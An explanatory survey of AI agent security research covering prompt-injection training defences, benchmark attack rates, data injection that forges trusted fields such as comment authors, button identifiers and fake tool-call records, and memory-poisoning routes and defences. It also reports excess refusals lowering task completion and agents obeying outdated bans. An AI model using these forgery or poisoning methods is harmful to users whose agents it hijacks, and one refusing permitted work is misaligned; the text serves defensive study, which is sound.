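A success message often means only that the service accepted the request. Li, Guo and colleagues sent five services a parameter missing from their definitions. One returned an error, and the other four returned normal results as if the parameter weren't there. Similarly, if an agent sends a price limit under a name that the travel service doesn't recognise, the service might ignore the limit, sell the ticket for $700 and report success.

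To confirm that a booking was made correctly, the agent should read it back and compare the price, date and passenger with what the user asked for. It should read from the booking system, because a cached page may still show what was there before the purchase. Some services accept a request and process it later, so the agent may have to wait before the booking appears.

An action may have succeeded even if the agent receives an error message. If the connection times out while the agent is buying a ticket, the service may have already sold it, and a second attempt would buy another one. The agent can check for a booking before trying again. Some services also let it attach a unique code to the purchase, so that they recognise a repeated request and don't charge twice.

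## Injected text that passes for trusted data

Training has made models much better at ignoring commands that attackers plant in emails, web pages and other outside text. But it helps far less when the planted text imitates a value that only the agent's tool should produce, such as the name of a comment's author.

### How models learn to ignore planted instructions

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an attacker opened a GitHub issue with a specially worded title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

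Developers try to prevent this by having the software pass the user's request and the outside data to the model as separate messages with different roles. They also train the model to follow instructions only from the trusted role. For each training example, they plant an instruction in the data and teach the model to prefer the answer that ignores it.

Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training method, also keeps the model close to its undefended version so that it stays useful. But it makes this comparison on inputs that contain an injection, where the undefended version often obeys the attacker. SecPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses a different target:

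π_target(y | x_injected) = π_undefended(y | x_clean)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to input x. The trained model should answer as the undefended model would have without the injected text. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model proposes eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and the training uses the best of the 240.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

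Chen and colleagues ran two kinds of attack in AgentDojo's simulated accounts, with three versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B. The first used a fixed set of texts, the same for every model. In the second, an adaptive attacker saw how the model responded, rewrote the text and tried again.

| Version of the model | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks lost to an adaptive attacker within 800 attempts |
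|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign seems to stop nearly all the fixed attacks, but it is barely better than no defence against the adaptive attacker. Some of the difference between the columns comes from the counting, because the last column counts a task as compromised if any one of 800 attempts works. SecPO's 8.8% is 7 of 80 tasks, which Chen and colleagues say matches the much larger GPT-5.5 with its additional defences.

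The number of attacks in a test can also mislead. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. New attacks then hijacked the first copy in up to 19 of 40 tasks and the second in up to 11. There were only 40 tasks, chosen because they were easy to attack, so the difference could be chance. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four comparisons. They attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks.

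The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

### How well current models resist

The best models now resist most planted instructions, even when the attacker can try several times. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often at least one of 15 attacks on a model succeeds. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and slightly higher for Anthropic's models. Some models that anyone can download and run did much worse. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some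 AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic's July 2026 document on the safety of Claude Opus 5 also reports how often attackers succeed in a single attempt. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the rates as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

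The success rate for a single prompt injection attempt doesn't show how often a persistent attacker will succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured 63% suggests that attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in others.

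OpenAI's own tests separate attacks typed directly into the chat from those hidden in content that an agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of hidden ones. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the 0.05% measures resistance to an attacker the model had already trained against. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives robustness scores of 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for hidden ones, so roughly 3% of hidden attacks still work.

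How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

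Chen and colleagues do not think the problem is solved. Some models owe part of their resistance to refusals. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which an agent must change its plan in response to what it reads, Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues found that excessive refusals caused much of the shortfall. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, also claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

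The attacks that still work look less like commands. Chen and colleagues examined 140 successful attacks on their SecPO-trained model in a larger set of agent tasks. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task, and in 75 cases the agent also completed that task. Chen and colleagues also expect attackers to supply false information, such as an invented bug report, and let the agent work out the harmful step itself.

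### When planted text passes for a trusted field

An email service supplies the sender's address and the message number, while the sender writes the subject and body. Choi and colleagues call what the service supplies trusted data (T) and what outsiders write untrusted data (U). The model's input also includes its instructions (I).

An attacker can add text A only to U, but what happens next depends on what the model takes that text to be. With "+ A" for "with the attacker's text added", the two forms of injection are:

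- Instruction injection: Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I + A, T, U)
- Data injection: Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I, T + A, U)

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker does the same thing in both cases. In the first case, the model responds almost as if the text were part of its instructions, and in the second, as if the service had supplied it. There, the instructions stay intact, so a defence that looks for foreign commands may miss the attack.

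The ≈ sign describes a successful attack. Attacks often fail because the model correctly reads the planted text as part of an email's body.

### Why a model may accept the wrong separators

A tool response needs separators to show where one field or record ends and the next begins. JSON, a common format for these responses, uses quotation marks and braces, which code called a parser reads by fixed rules. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it. The parser then treats the mark as part of the body, even if the text around it looks like a new email.

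Older injection attacks on databases and websites need exactly the right characters because they target parsers, which follow strict rules. Choi and colleagues found that attacks on models don't need this precision. A model interprets a tool's response from patterns in the whole text, so it may treat something that looks like a second email as one even if the separators are wrong.

In tests on GPT-5.2 with several kinds of false separator, attacks on JSON data succeeded 41.8% of the time when the forged record used escaped quotation marks, and 35.8% to 43.3% of the time when it used other characters, some of which have no role in JSON. A parser would not have accepted any of these as separators. The overall structure of the forged text mattered more than the choice of separator. Across six models, complete forged records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, but loose forged fields only 11.8%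 to 20.0%.

Exact separators mattered more when the forged text imitated page structure. GPT-5.2 accepted every forged element that used the real separators, and 20.0% to 53.3% of those that used substitutes. The lower rate for substitutes offers little protection, because web agents don't escape the real separators, so an attacker can use them.

### Forged elements, authors and tool calls

Choi and colleagues used the method against commercial and open-source agents, forging a different trusted value in each of three attacks.

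The first value is an element identifier. When a web agent reads a page, its software gives each element a number and keeps a private list of which number belongs to which element. The attacker writes a product review that imitates an entry for a harmless button but gives it the number of the "Buy" button. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to click the harmless button to open the rest of a review, and the software looks up the number and clicks "Buy". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.

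Element references protect an agent when a button moves, but they don't help here. The page hasn't changed since the agent read it, and the reference leads to the element that the software assigned to it. Only the description next to the reference number is false. A monitor that looks for changes between the reading and the click would therefore find none.

The second value an attacker can forge is a comment's author. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from the maintainer, recommending a harmful command as the fix. The agents normally refused commands from unknown users, so they were right to check the author, but the name they checked was forged. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to this attack.

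The third is the record of an earlier tool call. A developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and accept it if it is sound. The attacker's description of the change imitates a tool call and a response showing a harmless edit. The model takes this for a review it has already done, so it accepts the malicious change without requesting the real code. The same three coding agents were vulnerable.

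Separate roles for instructions and data don't rule out this last forgery. Chen and colleagues assume that well-written software keeps planted text in its assigned role, but they note that the text can still imitate a change of role from inside the message.

The attacker has to know the format the agent uses. For many agents, the source code or the displayed tool output reveals it. Where the format exists only on the provider's servers, Choi and colleagues had to trick the model into revealing it, which doesn't always work. They reported the flaws before publication, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them.

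### Results on six models

Choi and colleagues measured the effect without a full agent by giving models a single tool response and a question such as "Who wrote the first comment?" They counted an attack as successful if the model returned the attacker's value.

| Model | Forged values accepted in JSON | Forged values accepted in page structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
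| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models correctly answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the page-structure questions. The page-structure attack rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so they probably come from only a few distinct attacks, and the differences between models are imprecise.

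All six models date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may resist data injection better. Their scores on injected instructions don't show whether they do, because a model can resist one kind of attack far better than the other. When Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 as an agent on AgentDojo, 0.2% of 935 injected instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections.

This comparison shows that a model can learn to reject planted commands and still accept planted facts about half the time. It doesn't show that data injection is inherently 250 times as effective, because the 935 instructions were AgentDojo's existing fixed attacks, which developers have had since 2024 to prepare for, while the data injections were new. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often with planted instructions than these fixed attacks did.

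### Defences and their costs

Choi and colleagues then added defences to the GPT-5.2 agent and repeated the 108 data injections.

| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Input filter (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | Looks for planted instructions before the model reads the text | 50.0% |
| Alignment check (LlamaFirewall) | Asks a second model whether the action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
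| Planning first (IsolateGPT) | Makes the plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random identifiers | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| Separate reader (CaMeL without policies) | Has a model without tools extract values from untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL, normal) | Labels values by source and restricts their use | 23.1% |
| Action limits (Progent) | Checks each tool call against a policy | 22.2% |
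| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL, strict) | Also tracks indirect influence on later steps | 0% |

The input filter flagged none of the 108 data injections, although it caught 326 of the 935 planted instructions. It looks for the wording of commands, which a forged author's name doesn't contain. Even when filters detect an attack, they can keep the agent from finishing the user's task, because they often discard the whole email or document. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, an agent behind a filter called PromptGuard completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time under one attack.

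The alignment check instead failed because applying the supposed maintainer's fix fits the user's request. The check allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred 14 to a person. In 13 of those 14, the stated reason was unrelated to the forgery, which could lead the person to look in the wrong place.

When an agent plans before reading any data, the order of its steps is fixed, but the values that pass between them are not. If the plan is to read a list of invoices and pay the latest one, a forged invoice can decide who gets the money. Using a separate model to read untrusted text has a similar weakness. The model that chooses actions never sees the planted text, but that text can still alter the values the reader passes to it.

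**Random identifiers** make the format unpredictable. The software might rename the field "sender" to "sender_f7x9k2" and tell the model to trust only fields with that ending. An attacker can't know the code when writing the email. In the single-response tests, this reduced the attack success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and to zero on page structure, where the software replaces the element numbers with random codes. ChatGPT Atlas already used such codes, and the forged-button attack on it failed.

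The code has to stay secret. In tests where the attacker knew the code, between 60% and 100% of the page-structure attacks worked. Software should therefore generate new codes for each reading and keep them out of anything the page's author can see. The method also needs named fields or elements to attach the code to, which plain prose and Markdown don't have.

In the agent test, 28.7% of the attacks succeeded despite the random identifiers, mostly those that added a false item to a list. When asked for the total of all transactions, the model included the forged one even though it had the wrong identifier. An ordinary program that added up the parsed transactions would not make this mistake, because the parser would treat the forged transaction as words inside a text field. Without attacks, the agent completed slightly fewer of its tasks with random identifiers (83.3%) than with no defence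 (86.5%). Progent's action limits gave a similar result, with 81.4% of tasks completed, but someone or something has to write the policies.

Removing every character that could act as a separator does more harm to normal use. In the single-response tests, it reduced successful attacks to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on page structure. But correct answers without an attack fell to between 67.9% and 72.3% on JSON, and between 67.2% and 80.6% on page structure. It also damaged web addresses and file paths, which contain the same characters.

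Only strict data-flow tracking stopped all 108 attacks, but with it the agent completed only 35 of 96 ordinary tasks (36.5%) instead of 83. The strict rules block legitimate tasks that depend on outside text, such as paying the amount stated in an email when the user asks for it. The normal version performed worse than its design should allow because of a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from values the separate reader extracted, so those values passed the policy check. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

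### Why asking the user didn't help

Every agent that Choi and colleagues attacked in the coding experiments asked the user before running a command, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking. The attacks still succeeded because the dialogs didn't give users the information they needed to notice the forgery.

Claude in Chrome's dialog showed the website but not the element Claude was about to click. A user who had asked for a summary of reviews saw the same request whether the next click would open a review or buy the product. The dialog for accepting the code change showed the change's number but not its contents.

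When a coding agent asked to install the attacker's package, its dialog gave as the reason that the maintainer had suggested it. The model had written that reason after reading the forged comment, so the user was checking the agent's conclusion against the agent's own account of the evidence, which contained the same error.

Software could instead fill in the dialog from its own records. Before a click, it could show the real label of the element behind the identifier, "Buy" rather than "Read more". For a comment, it could show the author's name from the parsed response. Choi and colleagues didn't test such dialogs, and a user who approves dozens of requests a day may not read them. A developer could also read the proposed change, but then the agent's review would save no work.

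### When the tool's own values are false

In data injection, the attacker disguises outside text as the output of an uncompromised tool. An attacker who controls the tool or its data source can instead put false values directly into the trusted fields. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of attack in *AgentDrift*, using agents that give financial advice.

They used a *paired design*. Each agent went through the same 23-step conversation twice for each of ten clients, once with clean tool data and once with contaminated data. The agent's instructions and the client's messages stayed the same, so the researchers could compare the two sets of recommendations turn by turn. They repeated this with seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

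The contamination reversed the risk scores on a scale from 1 to 5, turning a score of r into 6 − r, so a speculative share with a risk of 5 appeared to have the lowest risk, 1. The researchers also changed figures such as volatility to match, added misleading headlines, and inserted a very risky fund with a displayed risk of 1. They made the contamination extreme as a stress test. Anyone who compared the scores with a reliable source would have noticed the reversal.

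A turn counted as unsuitable if at least one recommended product exceeded the client's stated risk tolerance, which was 2 for a cautious client, for example. Depending on the model, 65% to 93% of turns were unsuitable with contaminated data, compared with 46% to 78% with clean data. The agents had only ten shares to choose from, and the clients' choices didn't always match their stated tolerance. The contamination therefore accounts for only some of the unsuitable turns.

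No agent questioned the reliability of the tool data in any of the 1,563 contaminated turns. The agents' unsuitable advice began at the first contaminated turn and came mainly from the false data they read directly, not from what they had saved in memory.

The usual quality score barely registered the problem. This score, called NDCG, compares the agent's ranking with an expert's. Each product has a relevance grade, and products near the top count for more:

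DCG = Σ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Here rel(k) is the grade of the product in position k. Dividing the DCG by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives NDCG. The grades are the same for every client, however much risk the client can accept. Suppose Verizon and Amazon shares both have a grade of 3. Moving Amazon into Verizon's place at the top leaves the score unchanged, even if Amazon is too risky for the client.

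The ordinary score did not account for whether products were suitable, so it missed the damage from contaminated data. With that data, the average score was between 0.99 and 1.25 times its clean value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest quality score of the seven models and the highest share of unsuitable turns, at 92.6%. When Wu and colleagues set the grade of every unsuitable product to zero, the ratio fell to between 0.51 and 0.74.

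Less extreme contamination was harder to detect. When the researchers changed each risk score by at most one point, monitors for large discrepancies didn't detect the changes, yet the recommendations were still unsuitable in 93.9% of turns. Misleading headlines alone also changed the recommendations, and checking the numbers can't detect such headlines.

The defences against disguised text don't address this attack. A random identifier would correctly show that the risk score came from the tool. Data-flow tracking would also let the score through if its policy marks that tool as trusted. As with the seller's false fare, only a source that the attacker can't write to would reveal the error.

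### Why a tag inside the text can't prove its own origin

Provenance written next to each value, for example "source: airline, verified", can be forged along with the value. The author names and roles in the GitHub comments were provenance of this kind, and the attacker forged them. Likewise, a dishonest seller who can imitate a price field in a listing can imitate the tag beside it, and the model then receives a false fare marked as verified.

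A secret code in the tag makes forgery harder, but the model still has to detect when the code is missing. In the agent test, it often failed to do this while adding up a list. A digital signature has the same weakness if the model checks it by reading, because a model can't reliably tell a valid signature from a plausible string of characters.

The model's own statements about sources are also unreliable. When the coding agent wrote that the maintainer had suggested a package, it repeated a forged attribution in its own words, without referring to the original comment. Software that stored this sentence as provenance would record the maintainer as the real source.

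The authoritative record of where data came from therefore has to be kept outside the text the model reads. Ordinary code can create it when the response arrives, before the model sees it. A parser can still tell at that point that the seller's "fare" is part of the description field, and the code can record the field's name and who could write to it. The model's text may still include a source tag for convenience, but if the tag is "airline" and the stored record is "seller's description", the software should use the stored record.

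## Memories that outlast or misstate their source

When an agent reads a seller's claim on a web page, its context also contains the page's address and the text around the claim. A month later, the agent's memory may hold only a sentence, with no record of who wrote it or when. The sentence may no longer be true, or an attacker may have planted it.

### One memory from page to purchase

Suppose an agent compares ticket prices for a user on a Tuesday and buys a ticket three weeks later. The table follows one claim from the first task to the second.

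| Step | What happens | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | On Tuesday, the agent reads a listing in which a seller claims that the $500 fare includes the booking fee | Anything outside the part of the page it captured |
| Selected | The model picks out the claim as worth keeping | Conditions stated elsewhere in the listing |
| Summarised | The model shortens it to "Fare $500, fee included" | The fact that this is a seller's claim |
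| Stored | On Thursday, the software saves the summary with Thursday's date | The date of the reading |
| Retrieved | Three weeks later, a search for "fare" returns the summary | The account and region for which the page showed this fare |
| Acted on | The agent buys without looking for a fee | The chance to notice the mistake |

Here the model only drops the words that attribute the claim, so "a seller claimed that the fee is included" becomes "the fee is included".

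*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) connects this loss to two weaknesses. An agent's context mixes text from users, tools and web pages, and a model can't reliably tell afterwards where a statement came from. Developers also have models summarise a long context to save space (*compaction*), but the prompts for these summaries rarely require the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. The study doesn't measure how often summaries lose a source.

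Loading a claim from memory can also give it more authority than it had on the original page. The agent Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a seller's claim saved from a page can later appear alongside the developer's instructions.

The date in the example also makes the fare look two days newer than it is. The ageing model for tool responses works for memories too, but only if the software counts age from the original reading.

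### When a newer record withdraws a memory

A memory can keep a correct link to its source and still be out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents follow such links when they can follow only some of them.

In the main scenario, an agent takes over six one-line memories about a business with falling sales. One of them records that a targeted discount hurt customer retention, and forbids using it again. It links to a report from day 31. On day 68, a newer report withdraws the ban, but nobody updates the memory. The test then has two stages:

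1. On day 76, the agent may look up the sources of two of the six memories. A lookup returns the original record and, below it, any newer record that replaces it.
2. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent chooses one of five actions. The current record supports the discount.

The archived report from day 31 never changes, so an agent that reread only that report would still find the ban. The agent can learn of the withdrawal because the archive links the old record to the new one.

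Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic checked a memory far less often when it read like a settled rule. In Nakayashiki's tests, they looked up the source of a remembered ban in 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in a repeat. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban with neutral text, the rates rose to 66.9% and 72.9%.

In episodes where the newer report had withdrawn the ban, the agents still obeyed the ban 77.3% of the time in the first run, and 74.7% of the time both in the repeat and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first run, they followed the current record in all 32 episodes where they had looked it up, but in only 2 of the 118 where they hadn't.

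Nakayashiki then had the software use one of the two lookups to check the ban. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. A real system couldn't copy this method, because it wouldn't know in advance which memory was out of date, but the result shows how much these decisions depend on checking the right memory.

With more lookups, the agents reached the ban more often:

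| Lookups allowed | Agents that checked the ban | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 of 6 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 of 6 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 of 6 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

An agent with only six memories could check them all. The limit on checks simulates the situation of an agent with thousands of memories, which can check only a few before it acts.

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory didn't measurably help. Three of the six sources had newer records, and the dates didn't show which change mattered. But a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions under consideration raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150, with two lookups.

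The perfect score came from a favourable case. Three of the six memories stated limits, and the outdated one applied to the most tempting action. With a single lookup, the agents checked the outdated limit in 43.7% of episodes, not far above the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three. If the outdated limit had applied to a less obvious action, they might have used both lookups on limits that were still valid.

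The agents in this study were too cautious and mistakenly avoided a discount that the company had since allowed again. An outdated permission could do more harm, but the study doesn't include one. It also doesn't show how often real memories go out of date, because Nakayashiki wrote the scenarios.

### Outdated maps in plain sight

Nakayashiki's agents had to look up the correction, but the agents tested in *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) could see the correct information throughout.

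In the experiment, an agent crosses a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid in which about a quarter of the squares are holes. Stepping into a hole ends the episode. The agent has 64 memories, one for each square, such as a note that a square is safe ice. The researchers then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice. When these changes are clustered, they make about 14% of the memories wrong. At every step, the agent receives the whole current grid as text.

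The researchers compared four conditions, in which the agent used all the memories, checked them in a single query, filtered them with a method called OMCD, or had none. OMCD has the model identify which memories contradict the current grid, ten at a time, and removes those. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a hole when the changes were clustered. Each figure comes from 250 episodes.

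| Model | All memories | Single check | OMCD | No memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

OMCD cut GPT-4o's deaths by more than half, but all four models died slightly less often with no memories at all. Filtered memories helped GPT-4o get across more often, in 32.8% of episodes compared with 28.8% without memories, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without them (53.6% compared with 49.6%). In this test, the current grid already shows the agent every square. Memory may be more useful to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, because it would lose information by forgetting the rest.

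The effect is clearest in GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the four models. With unfiltered memories, its fatal runs averaged 8.5 steps and its successful runs 14.5. It was walking directly into holes that its memory listed as safe.

Better detection of outdated memories wouldn't have prevented the remaining deaths. When the researchers replaced OMCD's judgments with the correct answers, GPT-4o's success rate changed by at most two percentage points. In some runs, the agent stepped into a hole even though OMCD had removed the false memory and the grid showed the hole.

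The filter also depends on how well the model reads the current state. Sun and Zhang gave the models the same grids as pictures and scored how well they spotted outdated memories, where 1 is perfect. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887, almost as high as with text. GLM-5.1, which had done well with text, scored 0.067. It marked "safe" memories as outdated about equally often whether the square was a hole (4.5%) or ice (5.0%), so the picture had almost no influence on its answers. In a small navigation test with pictures, OMCD did not consistently help.

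### Four routes into memory

An attacker can plant a false memory in an agent through anything the agent reads, which is called *memory poisoning*. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context, but a poisoned memory can affect every later task that retrieves it.

Dash and colleagues describe four routes by which agents save long-term memories, and how an outsider can exploit each. They tested these attacks on two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, with 3,240 cases. In the table, "saved" is the share of attacks that made the agent save the memory the attacker wanted, and "used" is the share of those memories that affected a later session.

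| Route | What leads to the save | How an attacker exploits it | Hermes: saved, then used | OpenClaw: saved, then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Text asks the agent to remember something | Hides the request in a page or email, or ties it to a reply the user is likely to give | 43–76%, 86–93% | 18–68%, 14–44% |
| Standing policy | The system prompt asks the agent to save useful information | Presents a false claim as a useful fact, or invents a record of a past success | 65–73%, 35–42% | 8–32%, 6–12% |
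| Compaction | The context fills up or the session ends | Repeats a claim so that the summary includes it | 85%, 70% | 45%, 11% |
| Learned procedure | The agent turns a finished task into reusable steps | Gets a harmful step into the task | 58%, 62% | Not supported |

An attack has to pass both stages, so its overall success rate is the product of the two rates. Across the kinds of attack, this ranges from 26% to 71% on Hermes and from 0.5% to 9% on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from their memory designs. Hermes saves more readily, starts compaction at 2,200 characters, and loads its memories into every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

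Hermes revises its learned procedures after using them and treats a step that ran without an error as sound. If an attacker's step runs without an error, Hermes may build on it in later revisions.

Other models could have different rates. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also placed the attacker's text in the context, labeled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

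### From one page view to a later task

Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, studied how a visit to one website can affect a later task on another. Their attack needs no access to the agent's memory:

1. A seller hides an instruction in a product page, with a condition that makes it apply only on a different site.
2. The agent reads the page while shopping and completes the user's task as normal. Its software stores a record of the whole task, including the page's text.
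3. Days later, the user asks for something related on the other site, and the software retrieves the old record as background.
4. The condition now holds, and the agent may follow the instruction, for example by posting a favourable review of the seller's product.

Some defences limit an agent to the sites it needs for its current task. They don't stop this attack, because by the time the instruction takes effect, the agent has permission to use the second site.

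The researchers tested six models on about 280 pairs of tasks. The highest attack success rates were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini, 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures cover only the last stage of the attack. The researchers put the instruction into the stored records themselves and chose pairs of similar tasks so that retrieval would be plausible. In practice, an attack also fails if the agent never visits the page or never retrieves the record. The study covers only agents that store complete records. A summary might drop the hidden instruction, or keep it and drop its source.

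GPT-5-mini followed the planted text 3.6% of the time at first, but 32.5% of the time when the researchers made the second site ignore clicks, reverse scrolls and garble typed text. They conclude that agents under stress are easier to manipulate. But in this version, the planted text was an instruction to act only if the agent ran into such trouble, so the faults also met the attacker's condition. The agent was also allowed 37 steps instead of 15, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. Even on a site that worked normally, GPT-5.2 followed the planted text 22.3% of the time when the text was disguised as an urgent system notice.

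### How often poisoned memories change an agent's answers

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared agents built on ten models, using 1,227 cases that people had checked. (A different paper, from May 2026, has the same name.) Their cases have three levels of difficulty:

- **Single record:** One false memory does the damage, such as a wrong address for a company's server.
- **Several records:** The attacker plants pieces that look harmless alone but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.
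- **Delayed trigger:** The memory has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as writing the end-of-month report.

With poisoned memories and no defence, the agents gave the answer the attacker wanted in 54.7% (GPT-4o) to 66.9% (GPT-5) of cases. They answered 91% to 97% of cases correctly when their memories were not poisoned. GPT-5 had both the highest accuracy and the highest corruption rate, so more capable models were not safer. Poisoning through tool responses or messages from other agents worked more often than poisoning through the user's messages.

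The next table shows the average corruption rate across the ten models with some of the defences that the researchers tried.

| Defence | Single record | Several records | Delayed trigger | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Prefer reliable sources when retrieving | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Check consistency before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
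| Have a language model judge each save | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Combination of methods | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check nearly eliminates attacks that use a single record. It does less against the other two kinds, because each record can look harmless when the software decides whether to save it. Preferring reliable sources helps mainly against attacks that use several records, probably because these fail if retrieval leaves out one of them. All four defences kept accuracy on unpoisoned tasks at about 94%. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so attackers who adapt to the defences would probably do better.

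How an agent stores its memories also matters. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false information by email and calendar invitation to five memory systems, each tested with four models. About 98% of the attacks ended up in memory, and about 60% affected the agent's later behaviour. The only systems that didn't store every attack were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they read before saving it. Their rewriting sometimes damaged the planted text or made it harder to retrieve. Summaries can weaken an attack by accident because they lose detail, which is also how they strip an honest claim of its source.

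### When legitimate memories get in the way

Many high success rates for memory-poisoning attacks come from tests in which the agent starts with an empty memory, so the planted text has no legitimate memories to compete with. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated one such attack, MINJA, with legitimate memories already in place. In its original tests, MINJA had planted its memories more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's answers in over 70% of cases on most datasets.

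The agent answers questions about hospital patients and shares one memory among all staff. An ordinary user attacks it by planting a note claiming that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. If the attack works, a colleague who later asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data.

| Memory at the start | Memories retrieved per question | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama 3.1 8B |
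|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six legitimate memories | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate memories | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six legitimate memories | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

The agent retrieves the memories whose wording is closest to the question. A question about the first patient contains only that patient's number, while the planted note contains two patients' numbers, so legitimate memories about the first patient often match better. Retrieving more memories makes the planted note more likely to be included.

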